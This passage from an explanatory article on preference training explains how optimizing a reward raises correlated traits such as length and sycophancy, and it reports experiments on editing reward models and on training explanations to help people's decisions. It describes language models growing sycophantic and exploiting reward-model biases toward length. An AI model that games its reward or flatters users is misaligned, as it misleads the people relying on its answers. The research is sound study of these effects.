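| Long, incorrect | 10% | 5.4% |
| Short, correct | 10% | 14.6% |
| Short, incorrect | 40% | 21.5% |

The share of correct responses rises from 50% to 73%, as intended. The share of long responses also rises, from 50% to 64%, although length adds nothing to the reward. A weaker penalty would push that share toward 80%, because 80% of correct responses are long.

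Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general formula for such shifts:

change in an attribute's frequency = Cov(attribute, exp(reward / β)) / E[exp(reward / β)],

where the covariance and the average are over the base model's responses to the prompt. Here it gives 0.258 / 1.859, or 13.9 points. An attribute therefore becomes more common if it tends to occur in high-scoring responses, whatever the reason. The correlation has to exist among responses to the same prompt. If long responses were more often correct only because some topics call for both length and accuracy, training on correctness wouldn't make responses longer.

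Choosing the best of several samples has a similar effect. If a developer draws two responses from the same base model and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random, 65% of the selected responses will be long.

Shapira and colleagues propose the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing. This makes sense for agreement with false beliefs, which is a fault in itself. But for a harmless attribute such as length, the same approach can reduce the number of correct responses. In the example, a penalty of 0.57 points would keep the share of long responses at 50%, but 66% of responses would be correct instead of 73%.

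A developer who corrects a reward model therefore has to train a language model with it to learn what the correction does. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models with one of their reward models, before and after editing it, and had another AI model judge the results.

| Model | Reward | Words | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (initial model) | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
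| Qwen3-4B | Original | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (initial model) | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

The edited reward produced shorter and less sycophantic responses without lowering their judged quality. Because only the reward changed, this comparison is evidence of the edits' combined causal effect, although the verdicts depend on the AI judge.

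### Length in early preference training

The possibility of indirect effects complicates the early finding that preference training optimizes length. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, responses to open questions grew from 100 to 230 tokens on average, which accounted for nearly all of the gain in reward. Among responses of equal length, more of the gain remained for technical answers (53%) and for conversations with automatically generated labels (27%). If a gain disappears at equal length, the model could be rewarding length itself or something longer responses tend to contain.

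On open questions, the researchers' attempts to fix the reward models favor the first explanation. They balanced the training pairs so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so that reward model had apparently learned little besides length. On the conversations, balancing hardly changed the correlation, from 0.67 to 0.62.

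Rewarding length also changed other properties of the responses. The model that Singhal and colleagues trained with a length-only reward won 56% of comparisons on open questions with responses averaging 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight responses from the original model gave a higher average of 141 tokens but won only 48%. Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar spillover between length and sycophancy, in which training a model to exploit a reward model's bias toward one also increased the other.

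### Preferred explanations and better decisions

Even a reward model that copies people's preferences well may train a language model to do the wrong thing. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short social media posts, half of them written by AI. People judged whether a person or an AI wrote each post, using an explanation that pointed out features to look for but gave no verdict.

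The researchers trained one model on 18,891 human choices between explanations. They trained another to write explanations that would lead people to the right answer, using a simulator fitted to 21,263 human decisions. People preferred the first model's explanations to unoptimized ones 62.2% of the time, so the preference training had worked. A randomized experiment with 1,277 participants and 14,789 decisions then measured accuracy:

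| Explanation | All posts | Human-written posts | AI-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Trained on preferences | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Trained on decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

The decision training had an advantage because its reward used each post's true author, while the preference training's did not. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A third model was also trained using the true authors, with rewards for identifying them itself, yet its explanations led to only 54.7% accuracy. Replacing the human decisions with an AI's simulated ones gave 55.2%. The AI had identified the author 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for humans, so its decisions were a poor measure of what would help people.

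The website did not offer all the conditions at the same time, and only 97 people saw the preference-trained explanations. Differences between the groups could therefore explain some of the results, though probably not a gap of almost 10 points.

The preference data may explain why those explanations helped so little. For some AI-written posts, one explanation pointed toward an AI author and the other toward a human. People chose the one pointing toward an AI, the correct answer, 50.8% of the time. When one explanation was more than 50 words longer than the other, they chose the longer one 58.7% of the time. A reward model that reproduced these choices perfectly would have given almost no extra reward to explanations that pointed to the right answer.
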